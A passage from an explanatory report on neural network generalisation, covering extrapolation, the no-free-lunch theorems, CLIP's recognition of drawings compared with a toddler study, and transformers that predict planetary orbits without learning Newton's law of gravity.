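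Noise makes it harder still to choose between two such candidates. Suppose they differ by ε within the interval (as a root-mean-square average), and the learner has *n* measurements with noise of standard deviation σ. Aguilar and colleagues prove that no method of choosing can guarantee a better chance of being right than

Φ(√*n* · ε / 2σ)

where Φ(*u*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than *u* standard deviations above its mean. For the sine and the polynomial, ε is 0.0016. With 128 measurements and noise of 0.1, the limit is about 54%, hardly better than a coin toss. Guaranteeing 95% would take at least 42,000 measurements.

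Measurements from outside the interval help far more. In another experiment, the team trained four candidate models, including a sine model and two polynomials, on half a cycle of noisy data. The team picked the sine model 81% of the time when it compared the models on held-back training data, and every time when it compared them on the next half cycle. But that half cycle was as wide as the training interval. When the team tested on an interval 0.6% as wide, it picked the sine model between 57% and 69% of the time.

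Hume had already argued that any inference from observed to unobserved cases assumes that nature will carry on as before. Logic can't prove this assumption, because nature could change course without contradiction, and experience can't prove it without assuming it. Hume concluded that people make such inferences out of custom, a habit that repetition produces in the mind. In this report's terms, custom is an inductive bias. Goodman's example shows that "carry on as before" is not yet a definite bias, since emeralds that stay green and emeralds that stay grue would both be carrying on as before.

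### What the no-free-lunch theorems leave open

In the 1990s, the computer scientist David Wolpert and others proved the no-free-lunch theorems, which seem to make matters worse. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with bowls of oatmeal. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it tasted on the days before. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Every method is right all three times in exactly one history, wrong once in three histories, wrong twice in three, and wrong every time in one. This is because each morning the oatmeal can either match the prediction or not, so for any method, each sequence of right and wrong predictions corresponds to exactly one history. On average over the eight histories, every method is wrong half the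 time, so predicting that the oatmeal will taste as it did before does no better than predicting the opposite.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average, where the average gives every history equal weight. This weighting amounts to assuming that a fresh coin toss decides each outcome, and no method does well in a world where the past has no bearing on the future. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert needs a good reason for this assumption and has not given one. Without the assumption, a weaker result still holds. For any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. Every such algorithm therefore has an inductive bias, and none is best in every situation.

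The no-free-lunch theorems do not show that learning fails in the actual world, or that one algorithm is as good as another there. Nor do they support the claim that networks only interpolate, because they apply to all unseen cases, including those that lie between training cases. If they ruled out extrapolation, they would rule out interpolation too. Aguilar and colleagues point out that escaping the theorems and choosing between the sine and the polynomial have opposite remedies. Assuming that the function is smooth is enough to escape the theorems, but it doesn't help with the choice, since both functions are smooth. Data from beyond the interval would help with the choice, but the theorems would still apply to whatever cases remained unseen.

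A learner can still have good reasons for its predictions if it starts from some assumption. According to *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), learning theory can provide a justification relative to a model, but not an absolute justification of the model itself. If we assume that the unknown function has the form *a*·sin x + *b*·cos x, two exact measurements are almost always enough to find *a* and *b*, and therefore the function's value at every x. These predictions depend almost entirely on the assumed form, which the two measurements do not support.

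### Why a ReLU network continues in straight lines

A network's predictions outside its training data depend partly on its units. The networks above used units whose output levels off for large inputs, and their predictions levelled off too. A more common unit, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), computes max(0, z). Its graph is flat for negative z and rises in a straight line for positive z, with a corner at 0. A network with one input that combines many of these units produces a graph made of straight pieces joined at corners. Training can fit a curve closely by placing many corners where the curve bends, but fitting the data doesn't require corners further out. Beyond the last corner, the prediction continues indefinitely along a straight line.

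Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, use the example of a network that learns x² from inputs between −3 and 3. The slope of x² at x = 3 is 6, so a network that fits the curve well will continue at roughly 6x − 9:

| x | x² | 6x − 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | 36 | 27 |
| 10 | 100 | 51 |

The error is small at first and then grows without limit. Networks with other units fail differently. The output of a network of sigmoid units, which level off in both directions, flattened out at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The output of a network of GELU units, a smoother relative of ReLU common in language models, kept growing on both sides but too slowly. At x = 200 it was about 1,100, where the correct answer is 40,000.

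Any ReLU network must become linear eventually, because it has a finite number of corners. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that this happens soon after the data end. They proved it for two-layer networks in an idealised limit where the layers are infinitely wide and the training steps infinitely small. In experiments with ordinary networks, straight lines fitted the predictions outside the data with an R² that was always above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit.

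A ReLU network can extrapolate correctly when the right answer is a straight line. Xu and colleagues proved that, given enough data, it will learn a linear function everywhere as long as the training examples extend in every direction from the origin. If one of the input numbers never varies in training, the guarantee fails, and in their experiments the errors became much larger. This helps to explain Marcus's result with even numbers, because copying digits is a linear task but the last digit was always 0 in training. Rocha and colleagues give the further example of |x|, which a ReLU network can continue correctly because it is two straight lines that meet at 0, provided the training data includes that corner. A network trained on three teeth of a sawtooth graph will not reproduce the fourth, even though it has enough units to represent fifty.

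The straight-line result applies to networks whose output can be any number, but many networks have a last step that keeps the output within bounds. Rocha and colleagues cite experiments by Kang and colleagues in which the outputs of networks for images and other rich data drifted towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. That constant was roughly the best single guess for the training data as a whole. Neither a straight line nor a constant is useful for continuing a sine wave.

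### What counts as interpolation

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun's claim that learning in high dimensions always amounts to extrapolation rests on the *convex hull*, the smallest region that contains all the training points and every straight line between any two of its points. On a line, it is the interval from the smallest training value to the largest. A new case counts as interpolation if it falls inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions, which implies that the hull will usually miss a new point unless the number of training points exceeds about 2<sup>*d*/2</sup>/*d*. For 100 dimensions that is about 11 trillion points, and even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already used the same definition and noted that generalising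 from high-dimensional data requires extrapolation even when the test cases come from the training distribution.

Balestriero and colleagues tested whether new images fall between old ones after a trained network has processed them. The network they used was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and turns each image into 512 numbers. When they considered only 10 of those numbers, 90% of the test images were inside the hull of the training images. That fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

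On this definition, the claim that networks only interpolate is false, since almost everything they get right is extrapolation. But the definition does not distinguish the two sine networks. The first failed on inputs outside the hull of its training data. The second took points on a circle as input, and the hull of its training points is a polygon with its corners on that circle. Any other point on the circle lies outside the polygon, so the second network was also extrapolating, except where a test point coincided exactly with a training point. With the spacing used in the experiment, a new point would be outside the polygon by at most about 0.0003, but this counts as extrapolation just as the first network's step into a whole new cycle does.

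François Chollet's alternative, as Freeborn describes it, starts from the hypothesis that natural data lie on or near a *manifold*, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. For instance, photographs of one face from every angle vary in thousands of pixels but only a few underlying respects. A network learns to flatten the surface, and a new case is interpolation if it lies between known cases along that surface. The circle is a one-dimensional manifold, so this definition gives the natural answer for the second network. Freeborn thinks both sides are probably right, and that most successful predictions are extrapolation by the first definition and nearly interpolation by the second.

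Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tested the manifold view on networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. A second network compressed the activity of each classifier's last hidden layer, which had 128 units, and then reconstructed it. Eight numbers, or even four, were enough to keep the original accuracy. In that smaller space, most test images did lie inside the hull of the training images. But distance from the training images predicted errors better than whether an image lay inside the hull, especially in the more accurate networks.

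On the manifold definition, "networks only interpolate" is roughly true of these networks. But their test images came from the same collections as their training images, so the result gives little evidence of how they would handle unfamiliar cases. The claim also risks becoming impossible to refute, because whenever a network succeeds on a case that looks remote, a critic can say that the case must have been near the training data on the network's own manifold. To avoid this, someone has to specify the manifold before the test and predict which cases will fall outside it.

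Nearly every network interpolates in a third sense of the word. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends a theorem that the computer scientist Pedro Domingos published in 2020. According to the theorem, the output of a network trained by gradient descent equals its output before training plus a weighted sum over the training examples. An example has a large weight if adjusting the network to fit it would also have changed the output for the new input, so two inputs can be numerically far apart and still count as similar. The sine network that failed beyond the training interval and the one that succeeded both interpolate in this sense, so the theorem does not limit how far from its training data a network can be accurate.

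### Where a good representation comes from

Whether a test requires extrapolation therefore depends on the representation, and the hard part of the sine problem was finding the right one. Aguilar and colleagues tested whether networks could learn it by training transformers to label positions in a sequence whose labels repeated after a fixed number of steps. With the correct period built into the inputs, the networks made almost no errors on positions beyond the training range. With four adjustable frequencies instead, they learned the training positions perfectly, but their average error beyond them was between 33% and 67%, depending on the length of the period. Results varied so much between runs that some had probably found the period while others had missed it completely, and the training error did not distinguish between them. In a related test on another periodic task, a network whose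 frequency was wrong by 10% fitted the training data slightly better than one with the exact frequency, but did about thirty times worse outside the training range.

A good representation may still leave the learner some extrapolation. Taking logarithms of both x and y turns y = x² into a straight line. Aguilar and colleagues trained learners on noisy data with x between 1 and 2 and tested them between 2 and 10. Linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.2%, but a network with the same inputs had an error of 83.3%, hardly better than without the logarithms. Unlike the circle, the logarithm leaves new inputs outside the training range, so the learner still needs the right bias to continue the line.

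In most successful cases, people have supplied the representation. Aguilar and colleagues took a network that identifies genes and built in facts about the genetic code, such as that cells read genes three letters at a time. After training on yeast, the standard versions scored about 0.45 on the tuberculosis bacterium, where chance is 0.5, and the modified version scored 0.75. Xu and colleagues argue that networks which find shortest paths through larger maps than they trained on succeed because their designers built the non-linear step, taking a minimum, into the architecture, so the network only has to learn a linear step. Rocha and colleagues generalise from such examples, arguing that a network works outside its training distribution only if it computes something with the same structure as the process behind the data, and that in current systems this structure comes from people.

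The second half of that claim seems too strong, because training on other data can also supply a useful bias. Aguilar and colleagues gave one cycle of the sine wave to TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on many other series of measurements, without adding sines or cosines as inputs or training it further. Its error on the next cycle was only 8.9%. It also wrongly continued the polynomial as a sine wave, though a person who saw only that stretch of the curve would probably have done the same. Pretraining does not reliably help, since TabPFN, a model pretrained for tables of data, had an error of 226% on the same test. Researchers have also tried to give networks biases that would lead them to a physical law, and to produce biases through meta-learning, which trains a network on many related tasks.

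A person who sees one cycle of a wave and draws the next may be relying on earlier experience of swings, tides and seasons, much as TimesFM relies on its earlier training. The assumption that the wave repeats could also be innate.

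## Recognising drawings after training on photographs

Nobody can list everything a person has seen, but Hochberg and Brooks (1962) came closer to doing so for pictures. In *Pictorial Recognition as an Unlearned Ability*, they studied a boy whose parents kept pictures away from him until he was about 19 months old. He learned his words from toys and other solid objects, and nobody named a picture in his hearing. His parents could not shield him completely. A Japanese print hung in a room he often passed through, billboards lined the roads, and his high chair had a transfer of babies on it. Six times he came across a picture book or the label on a jar of baby food.

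This stage ended when the child began to look for pictures himself. He glimpsed a horse on the television in the next room and cried "dog", and he pointed to the transfer on his high chair and said "baby". The experimenters then handed him 21 cards, one at a time, with line drawings and photographs of things he knew, such as a car, a shoe, a doll and a key. With one exception, he saw the drawing of an object before any photograph of it, so he could not match the drawing to a photograph he had already recognised.

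A toddler's speech is hard to understand, and parents may hear what they hope to hear. Hochberg and Brooks therefore played recordings of the session to two judges who had not been there. The judges first listened to the boy naming real objects, to get used to his pronunciation. They then received a list of eight possible names and used his answers to work out which object each card showed. For the line drawings, they identified the correct object far more often than expected by chance (p well under 0.01).

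The statistics show that this boy was not guessing, but they don't measure how many other children would do the same. The data were also messy. He gave his sister's name to one picture because she had just walked into the room, and the judges may have mistaken "thank you" for "shoe". In *Pictorial Perception and Culture*, Deregowski (1972) concluded from experiments in Africa that perceiving pictures requires some form of learning. The two findings may be compatible. The one earlier African study that Hochberg and Brooks thought relevant was about judging where things are in the space a picture depicts, which could need practice even if recognising a shoe does not.

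Hochberg and Brooks use "unlearned" in their study's title in a limited sense. They infer that people have an unlearned tendency to respond to lines on paper as they have learned to respond to the edges of real surfaces. They allow that the ability to recognise pictures might be a by-product of learning to see in three dimensions, and they deny that their study settles the dispute between nativists and empiricists about space. The study does count against the idea that pictures are like words, with meanings that someone has to teach.

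### Why CLIP seemed to manage it too

Image classifiers of the 2010s were much worse at this. Most of them learned from ImageNet, where only around 1% of the roughly 1.3 million images are *renditions*, the researchers' term for drawings, paintings and similar images. The classifiers' accuracy fell steeply on test sets of sketches and other renditions. One explanation is that they relied heavily on texture, such as a cat's fur, which a pencil outline leaves out.

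In 2021 CLIP appeared to have overcome the problem, because it did far better on sketches than the ImageNet classifiers had. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for a caption. Training adjusts both networks so that an image's list is closer to its own caption's list than to other captions' lists. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a caption for every possible answer, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest. Engineers call this *zero-shot* classification because it needs no labelled examples from the test.

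Work from 2022 traced the improvement to CLIP's training data rather than to the captions, the number of images or the training method. The data might have helped because its huge variety of photographs taught CLIP what a cat looks like in general, or because it included plenty of drawings of cats. In 2023 a team removed the training images that most resembled the test images and found that CLIP still did well, which seemed to favour the first explanation. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) later showed that the cleaned data still contained at least 11 million renditions, such as drawings, because the earlier team had removed near-copies of the test images but not other images in the same style.

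### Training without the drawings

To remove the style, Mayilvahanan and colleagues started with about 200 million captioned images from the web. One of them labelled a random 19,000 as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mostly by whether the texture was fine and realistic or flat and simplified. The team trained classifiers on 13,000 of these labels and made them strict enough that their natural and rendition labels were right 98% of the time on a validation set. This left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, and the team discarded the other 64%. They also used the classifiers to clean the test sets, several of which mixed photographs with drawings.

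They then trained CLIP from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. The table gives its average accuracy on the cleaned tests.

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of the web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Natural, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

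When trained without renditions, CLIP lost 55% of its accuracy on renditions and none on photographs. The loss was similar for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so training on more photographs would probably not have closed the gap. CLIP kept its advantage over ImageNet classifiers on unusual photographs but lost most of it on renditions.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not check whether the natural images showed the same objects as the random sample. If some objects appear on the web mainly as drawings, the filter would have removed those objects along with the style. The score on photographs did not fall, which suggests that missing objects were not the main cause of the lower score on drawings.

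CLIP learns something about drawings from photographs, though much less than it learns from drawings, so their abstract goes too far in calling its generalisation an illusion. The tests had between 200 and about 1,000 possible answers, so guessing would score less than 1%, and 17.8% is far above that. A few drawings may have slipped through the filter, but the team also found that a model that had seen more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given score.

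Amodei's view that breadth of data matters fits these results well, since adding a new kind of image helped where adding more of the same kind did not. But they don't show that breadth takes a model beyond what it has seen, because the added images came from the very styles in the test. (Puzzle tests raise the same problem when developers train on tasks that cover the test's whole range.)

### Other styles and other objects

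Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, separated the two kinds of help. They trained smaller CLIP models on photographs of every object in the test, added different sets of other images, and tested them all on sketches of those objects. "Other styles" means clip art, paintings, infographics and quick doodles, which also covered every object.

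| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other objects on the list of possible answers | 19.2% |
| Sketches of objects not on the list | 27.1% |
| Other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of other objects on the list | 28.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of objects not on the list | 36.9% |
| Other styles, and sketches that include the tested objects | 44.3% |

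A model that had never seen a sketch improved from 19.5% to 30.1% when other styles were added to its training. This was about 43% of the improvement from adding both those styles and sketches of the tested objects. Training on more styles therefore partly makes up for a style missing from CLIP's training, and it helps more when the missing style resembles the others. No mixture of styles was enough for the doodles. Kempf and colleagues found that inside the network, doodles shared few features with other images of the same objects.

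The second row is more surprising, because adding sketches of other objects did not help at all. A model trained on photographs of dogs and cats, and on sketches of cats, needs only to combine what it has learned to recognise a sketch of a dog. Kempf and colleagues suspected the model had learned that sketches only show the objects sketched in its training data, which was true throughout training. They tested this by training on sketches of objects that were not possible answers in the test, and accuracy rose by about 8 points. Marcus's network made a similar mistake when it treated the final 0 as part of the rule.

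### What ten times as many examples buy

An object can also be rare in training whatever its style. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, took 4,029 concepts from 27 common tests and counted how often each appeared in five training sets of 3 million to 400 million images. An image counted only if its caption contained the word and a separate program also detected the thing in the picture. They compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. For CLIP's accuracy, the pattern was roughly

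*A*(*n*) = *a* + *b* · log₁₀ *n*

where *n* is the number of training images that show the concept, and *a* and *b* depend on the model and the test. Since log₁₀(10*n*) is log₁₀ *n* + 1, ten times as many examples always add the same amount, *b*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *b* is 10 percentage points and that a model recognises a certain bird 30% of the time after 100 examples. It would then reach 40% with 1,000 examples, 50% with 10,000 and 60% with 100,000. The first gain takes 900 extra pictures and the third takes 90,000. Doubling the examples adds only 3 points. Reaching 90% would take 100 million pictures of this bird, more than all the photographs in Mayilvahanan and colleagues' filtered set.

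The pattern remained when Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, and when they used models trained entirely on artificial images. They also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet.

This is good evidence that CLIP learns rare things poorly, but it is only a correlation, and some rare things may be harder to recognise anyway. For example, a wormsnake looks more like other snakes than a car looks like a tree. The gap between the rare concepts and ImageNet also seemed to narrow for the largest models, so the difficulty of learning a rare concept probably depends on model size. The formula can't be used to predict what happens with a concept the model has never seen, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.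 Testing that requires experiments that leave something out of the training data completely, as was done with the sketches.

### Machine vision in late 2026

Current models are far better than the CLIP models in these experiments. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 current models on 544 questions that people find easy. In one, the model sees a group of coffee mugs and must say how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models each answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

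The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants, and Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model answered all four correctly on repeated tries. On this stricter measure, the five best models averaged 85.8%. The highest score was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers were on questions of visual perception. More time to reason helped much less with these than with questions about text and symbols.

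Marcus's word "pointillistic" fits a model that answers one version of a question and misses the next. But Kelly and colleagues chose their questions partly to show such failures. They required that at least one of five slightly older models get the first question in each group wrong at least once in four tries, and that the failure look absurd. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often models fail on ordinary pictures.

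The failures may also have nothing to do with unfamiliar images. The web has many images of mugs and neon signs, though perhaps few captions that count the mugs without steam. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual tasks that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses, and warns that such failures do not show what causes them. Outsiders cannot repeat the filtering experiment on these models, and a model that now recognises sketches reliably may have learned to do so from millions of sketches.

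### Whether people also depend on wide coverage

One reply is that people also need experience with drawings to recognise them. Most children in rich countries see picture books, cartoons and packaging long before anyone tests them, and adults tell them what the pictures show. If people rely on this experience, it is unfair to remove drawings from CLIP's training data and then fault it for recognising them poorly.

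The boy in Hochberg and Brooks's study is a problem for this reply because he recognised drawings without ever having been told what a picture showed. He had seen a few pictures, but he could not have learned from the transfer on his high chair, for example, that its shapes went with the word "baby". By contrast, every drawing in CLIP's training data came with a caption.

His success doesn't prove that he recognised drawings better than the CLIP model trained on natural images. He had a small vocabulary, and the judges chose among eight names, while CLIP had to choose among hundreds. With only eight possible answers, CLIP would have scored well above 17.8%.

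The boy's other experience may also have prepared him for drawings better than web photographs prepared CLIP. He had seen solid objects from many sides and in changing light, and whatever infants already know about objects may have helped too. The things he learned to name were largely toys, and Hochberg and Brooks report that nearly all were either a single colour or had separate colours for parts such as a doll's hair and dress. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used the same kind of flat, simplified surfaces to tell renditions from photographs. A child who learns "car" from plain toy cars cannot rely much on texture and has to go by shape, which an outline drawing preserves.

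If that is what happened, the boy didn't need to have seen a wide range of drawings, but he still relied heavily on experience of the right kind of object. A test would be to train a network on video of a toddler's toys and surroundings, with no pictures in view, and then show it the 21 cards. If it named the line drawings, a general learner with suitable experience would be enough to explain the boy's result. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the network might lack an innate response to edges or just a better general method of learning.

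## Predicting planetary orbits without finding the law of gravity

A line drawing of a shoe still has the shoe's outline, but a law of physics has to cover things that look nothing alike, such as a falling apple and the Moon. Finding such a law is therefore a harder test of how far a learner can generalize beyond its examples. Planetary orbits are a useful case because Johannes Kepler and Isaac Newton both accounted for them, but Newton's account applies to far more phenomena than Kepler's.

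In the early seventeenth century, Kepler worked out that each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, one of the two points inside an ellipse that fix its shape. He also found that the square of a planet's orbital period, divided by the cube of its average distance from the Sun, is the same for every planet. These rules predict positions very well, but they give no reason for the pattern. Newton later proposed that any two bodies attract each other with a force

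*F* = *G* · *m*₁ · *m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Kepler's rules follow from this law and Newton's laws of motion. For a planet of mass *m* on a circular orbit around a star of mass *M*, the star's pull has to equal the force that holds the planet on its circle:

*GMm*/*r*² = *m*(2π/*T*)²*r*, and so *T*²/*r*³ = 4π²/(*GM*)

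Kepler's constant therefore depends on the mass of the star. Around a star twice as heavy as the Sun, a planet at Earth's distance would complete its orbit in about 258 days. Nobody could have worked that out from Kepler's rules and the Sun's planets alone. The planet's own mass cancels, so we can't infer it from the planet's path.

Newton's law also covers motion that isn't elliptical. *Benchmarking Machine Learning for Chaotic Three-Body Dynamics in Astrophysics* (2026) tests learning systems on groups of three bodies, which obey the law but can move chaotically, so a tiny change at the start leads to a very different path.

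### Accurate orbits and false laws

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did would also learn Newton's law. The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. Each system became a sequence of positions, one week or six months apart. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins about 2 million kilometres wide, and the network learned to predict the next bin the way a language model predicts the next word.

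The network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last known position. But these solar systems came from the same distribution as the training data. The simulation also left out the planets' pull on one another, so the orbits were ellipses and Kepler's laws would have been enough to predict them.

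To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues devised the *inductive bias probe*. It infers a network's bias from how the network generalises on new tasks with very few examples, and it has five steps:

1. Choose a theory of the data and list the quantities that matter in it, which together make up the *state*. For Newton, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
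2. Make 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. Every input is part of an orbit, and every output is a number calculated from the state. The formula for the number changes from one dataset to the next.
3. Train a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
4. Give all 100 copies the same new orbits, and measure how similar their answers are for each pair of orbits.
5. Do the same with an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state directly, and compare the two.

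A network that relied on the Newtonian state would give similar answers for two orbits when, and only when, the oracle did. This network often gave similar answers for orbits with very different states, and different answers for orbits with nearly the same state.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello, where the state is the position of the pieces. After training on 20 million games, a transformer's preferred move was legal 99.9% of the time, but the probe showed only a weak bias towards the state of the board. The network tended to confuse boards that allow the same legal moves, which it didn't need to tell apart for its training task. The training still helped with other tasks. A network that had already learned Othello could be trained to judge which colour had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. So a low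 score on the probe does not mean a network has learned nothing about the state.

The team also tested the network on gravity itself. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the eight planets of the real solar system, giving it the correct force for 1% of the positions. It predicted the force at the other positions poorly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers, on its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems.

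| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(*e*<sup>*m*₂</sup>)) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three do not contain the distance. The same program recovered Newton's law all five times when it was run on the predictions of an oracle given the true state.

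Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The formulas may not support that conclusion, because all five came from the same fine-tuned network, and a program that searches for a short formula will return one even if the predictions are mostly noise. It is safer to conclude only that the network predicted forces badly.

The force depends on the planet's mass, which the network could not infer from the path. To allow for this, the team included two correct forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data, enough to determine the missing constant. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. It did no better, and the formula this time was *m*₁/*e*<sup>*r*</sup>.

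Three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also did poorly on a small version of the force test, although their training data surely included Newton's law. Each was given a planet's positions and ten correct values out of 450, but was not told that the values were forces. Training on text that included the law evidently did not ensure that these models would recognise it in a list of numbers, though much stronger models have since appeared.

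### Three general assumptions

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to three missing inductive biases and tests a fix for each on simpler simulations.

The first is *spatial smoothness*, the assumption that nearby places are alike. Dividing space into bins removes it. The network represents each bin by a list of numbers that are random at first, so neighbouring bins start out no more alike than distant ones, and the network has to learn their order during training. Liu and colleagues tested how well a weighted sum of these numbers could recover the true coordinate in Vafa and colleagues' trained network. The R² was only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. The network predicted orbits so accurately that it must have had better information about position in some other form.

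More data did improve the map. In experiments with sine waves, Liu and colleagues found that

1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 · *V*<sup>1.33</sup> / *D*<sup>1.15</sup>

where *V* is the number of bins and *D* the number of positions in the training data. With ten times as many bins, the network needs about 14 times as much data for an equally good map. This formula comes from small experiments. With 7,000 bins, the improvement had slowed markedly by 100 million positions, and cutting the number of bins to 128 helped far more. Giving the network plain coordinates instead of bins avoids the problem altogether.

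But plain coordinates cause a second problem. To forecast a whole orbit, the network has to use each prediction as an input for the next, so small errors grow. The predicted planets soon fell into the star or flew off into space. Liu and colleagues restored *spatial stability* by adding random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the correct next position as the target, which taught the network to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, plain coordinates gave better forecasts than bins at every training set size. Without noise, they could do worse than bins on large training sets, which may be why Vafa and colleagues found that bins worked better.

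The repaired network predicted orbits well, but it still didn't calculate forces accurately. The third bias, *temporal locality*, is the assumption that the next state depends only on the immediate past. For a short time step Δ, Newton's laws give approximately

***r***(*t* + Δ) ≈ 2***r***(*t*) − ***r***(*t* − Δ) − Δ² · *GM* · ***r***(*t*) / |***r***(*t*)|³

where ***r*** is the planet's position relative to the star. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed, and the third is the star's pull. Only the last two positions appear, so Liu and colleagues reduced the network's context, the number of past positions it could use, from 100 to 2. They then tested how well a weighted sum of the network's internal values could recover the force, and how well it could recover the measurements of the ellipse.

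| Context | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

With a long context, the network apparently fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues it, as Kepler would have done, while with a short context it seems to calculate the force. The Kepler-like network also predicted orbits more accurately, because a curve fitted to 100 positions is less sensitive to errors in any one of them. Choosing the network with the best predictions would therefore have meant choosing the Kepler-like one over the one that seems to calculate the force.

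### How much physics the assumptions contain

None of the three biases refers to mass, force or gravity, and all of them could help with other data that change smoothly over time, such as sound. They are general by Buckner's standard, so the experiment favours moderate empiricism over the view that a learner must start with knowledge of the subject.

But the designers used some knowledge of the answer when they tried a context of two. They knew that two past positions are enough for Newton's equation, which a learner looking for an unknown law would not know. Two positions were enough here only because every star in the simulation pulled equally hard. A planet's last two positions show how fast it is moving but not how heavy its star is. In Vafa and colleagues' simulation, where the heaviest stars had ten times the mass of the lightest, a network limited to two positions often could not have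 predicted where the planet would go next.

The network also may not use the force in its predictions. By the equation above, the force is roughly proportional to the next position, minus twice the current one, plus the previous one. A network that predicts well may therefore contain the force in a readable form without using it to calculate the prediction. A summary from IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes stronger evidence of such use in a simpler system, an oscillator. Researchers suspected that a transformer was using the matrix exponential, a standard mathematical tool for such systems. When they altered the transformer's internal representation of it, the predictions changed as the formula implied.

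Liu and colleagues did not use Vafa and colleagues' probe, and they only speculate that a Newton-like network would handle cases far outside its training. Such a network might calculate the force correctly at the distances it has seen and still miscalculate it at greater distances, just as a ReLU network that has learned *x*² between −3 and 3 goes wrong outside that range.

A plain-language summary of *From Kepler to Newton* attributes the improvement to these assumptions rather than to more data or larger models. This is fair for more data of the same kind, since any number of ellipses would fit Kepler's account as well as Newton's. But different data might help. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu suggests more varied tasks as an alternative to built-in biases, because Newton's law still applies to chaotic motion, whereas continuing an ellipse doesn't work. Trying such tasks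 would be a good test of Amodei's view that broad data are enough. Liu also points out that people can predict a ball's path without solving Newton's equations, perhaps by continuing its curve, which would mean that people often predict motion in a Kepler-like way too.

Later experiments suggest that general biases help but do not solve the problem. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the bins but gave the network positions relative to the star. They also trained its internal description of each planet to change predictably as the planet moved, which required no information about forces or masses. They then fine-tuned the network on 25 correct forces per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between predicted and true directions, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. The average was 0.544, compared with 0.337 for the plain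 network. It fell to 0.413 when they doubled the star's mass without further training, even though doubling the mass does not change the direction of the force. They pretrained each network only once, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### Moving balls on video

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues tested whether networks could learn even simpler laws from video. They trained video generators from scratch on simulated scenes of a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling along a curve. The network received three frames and had to generate the rest.

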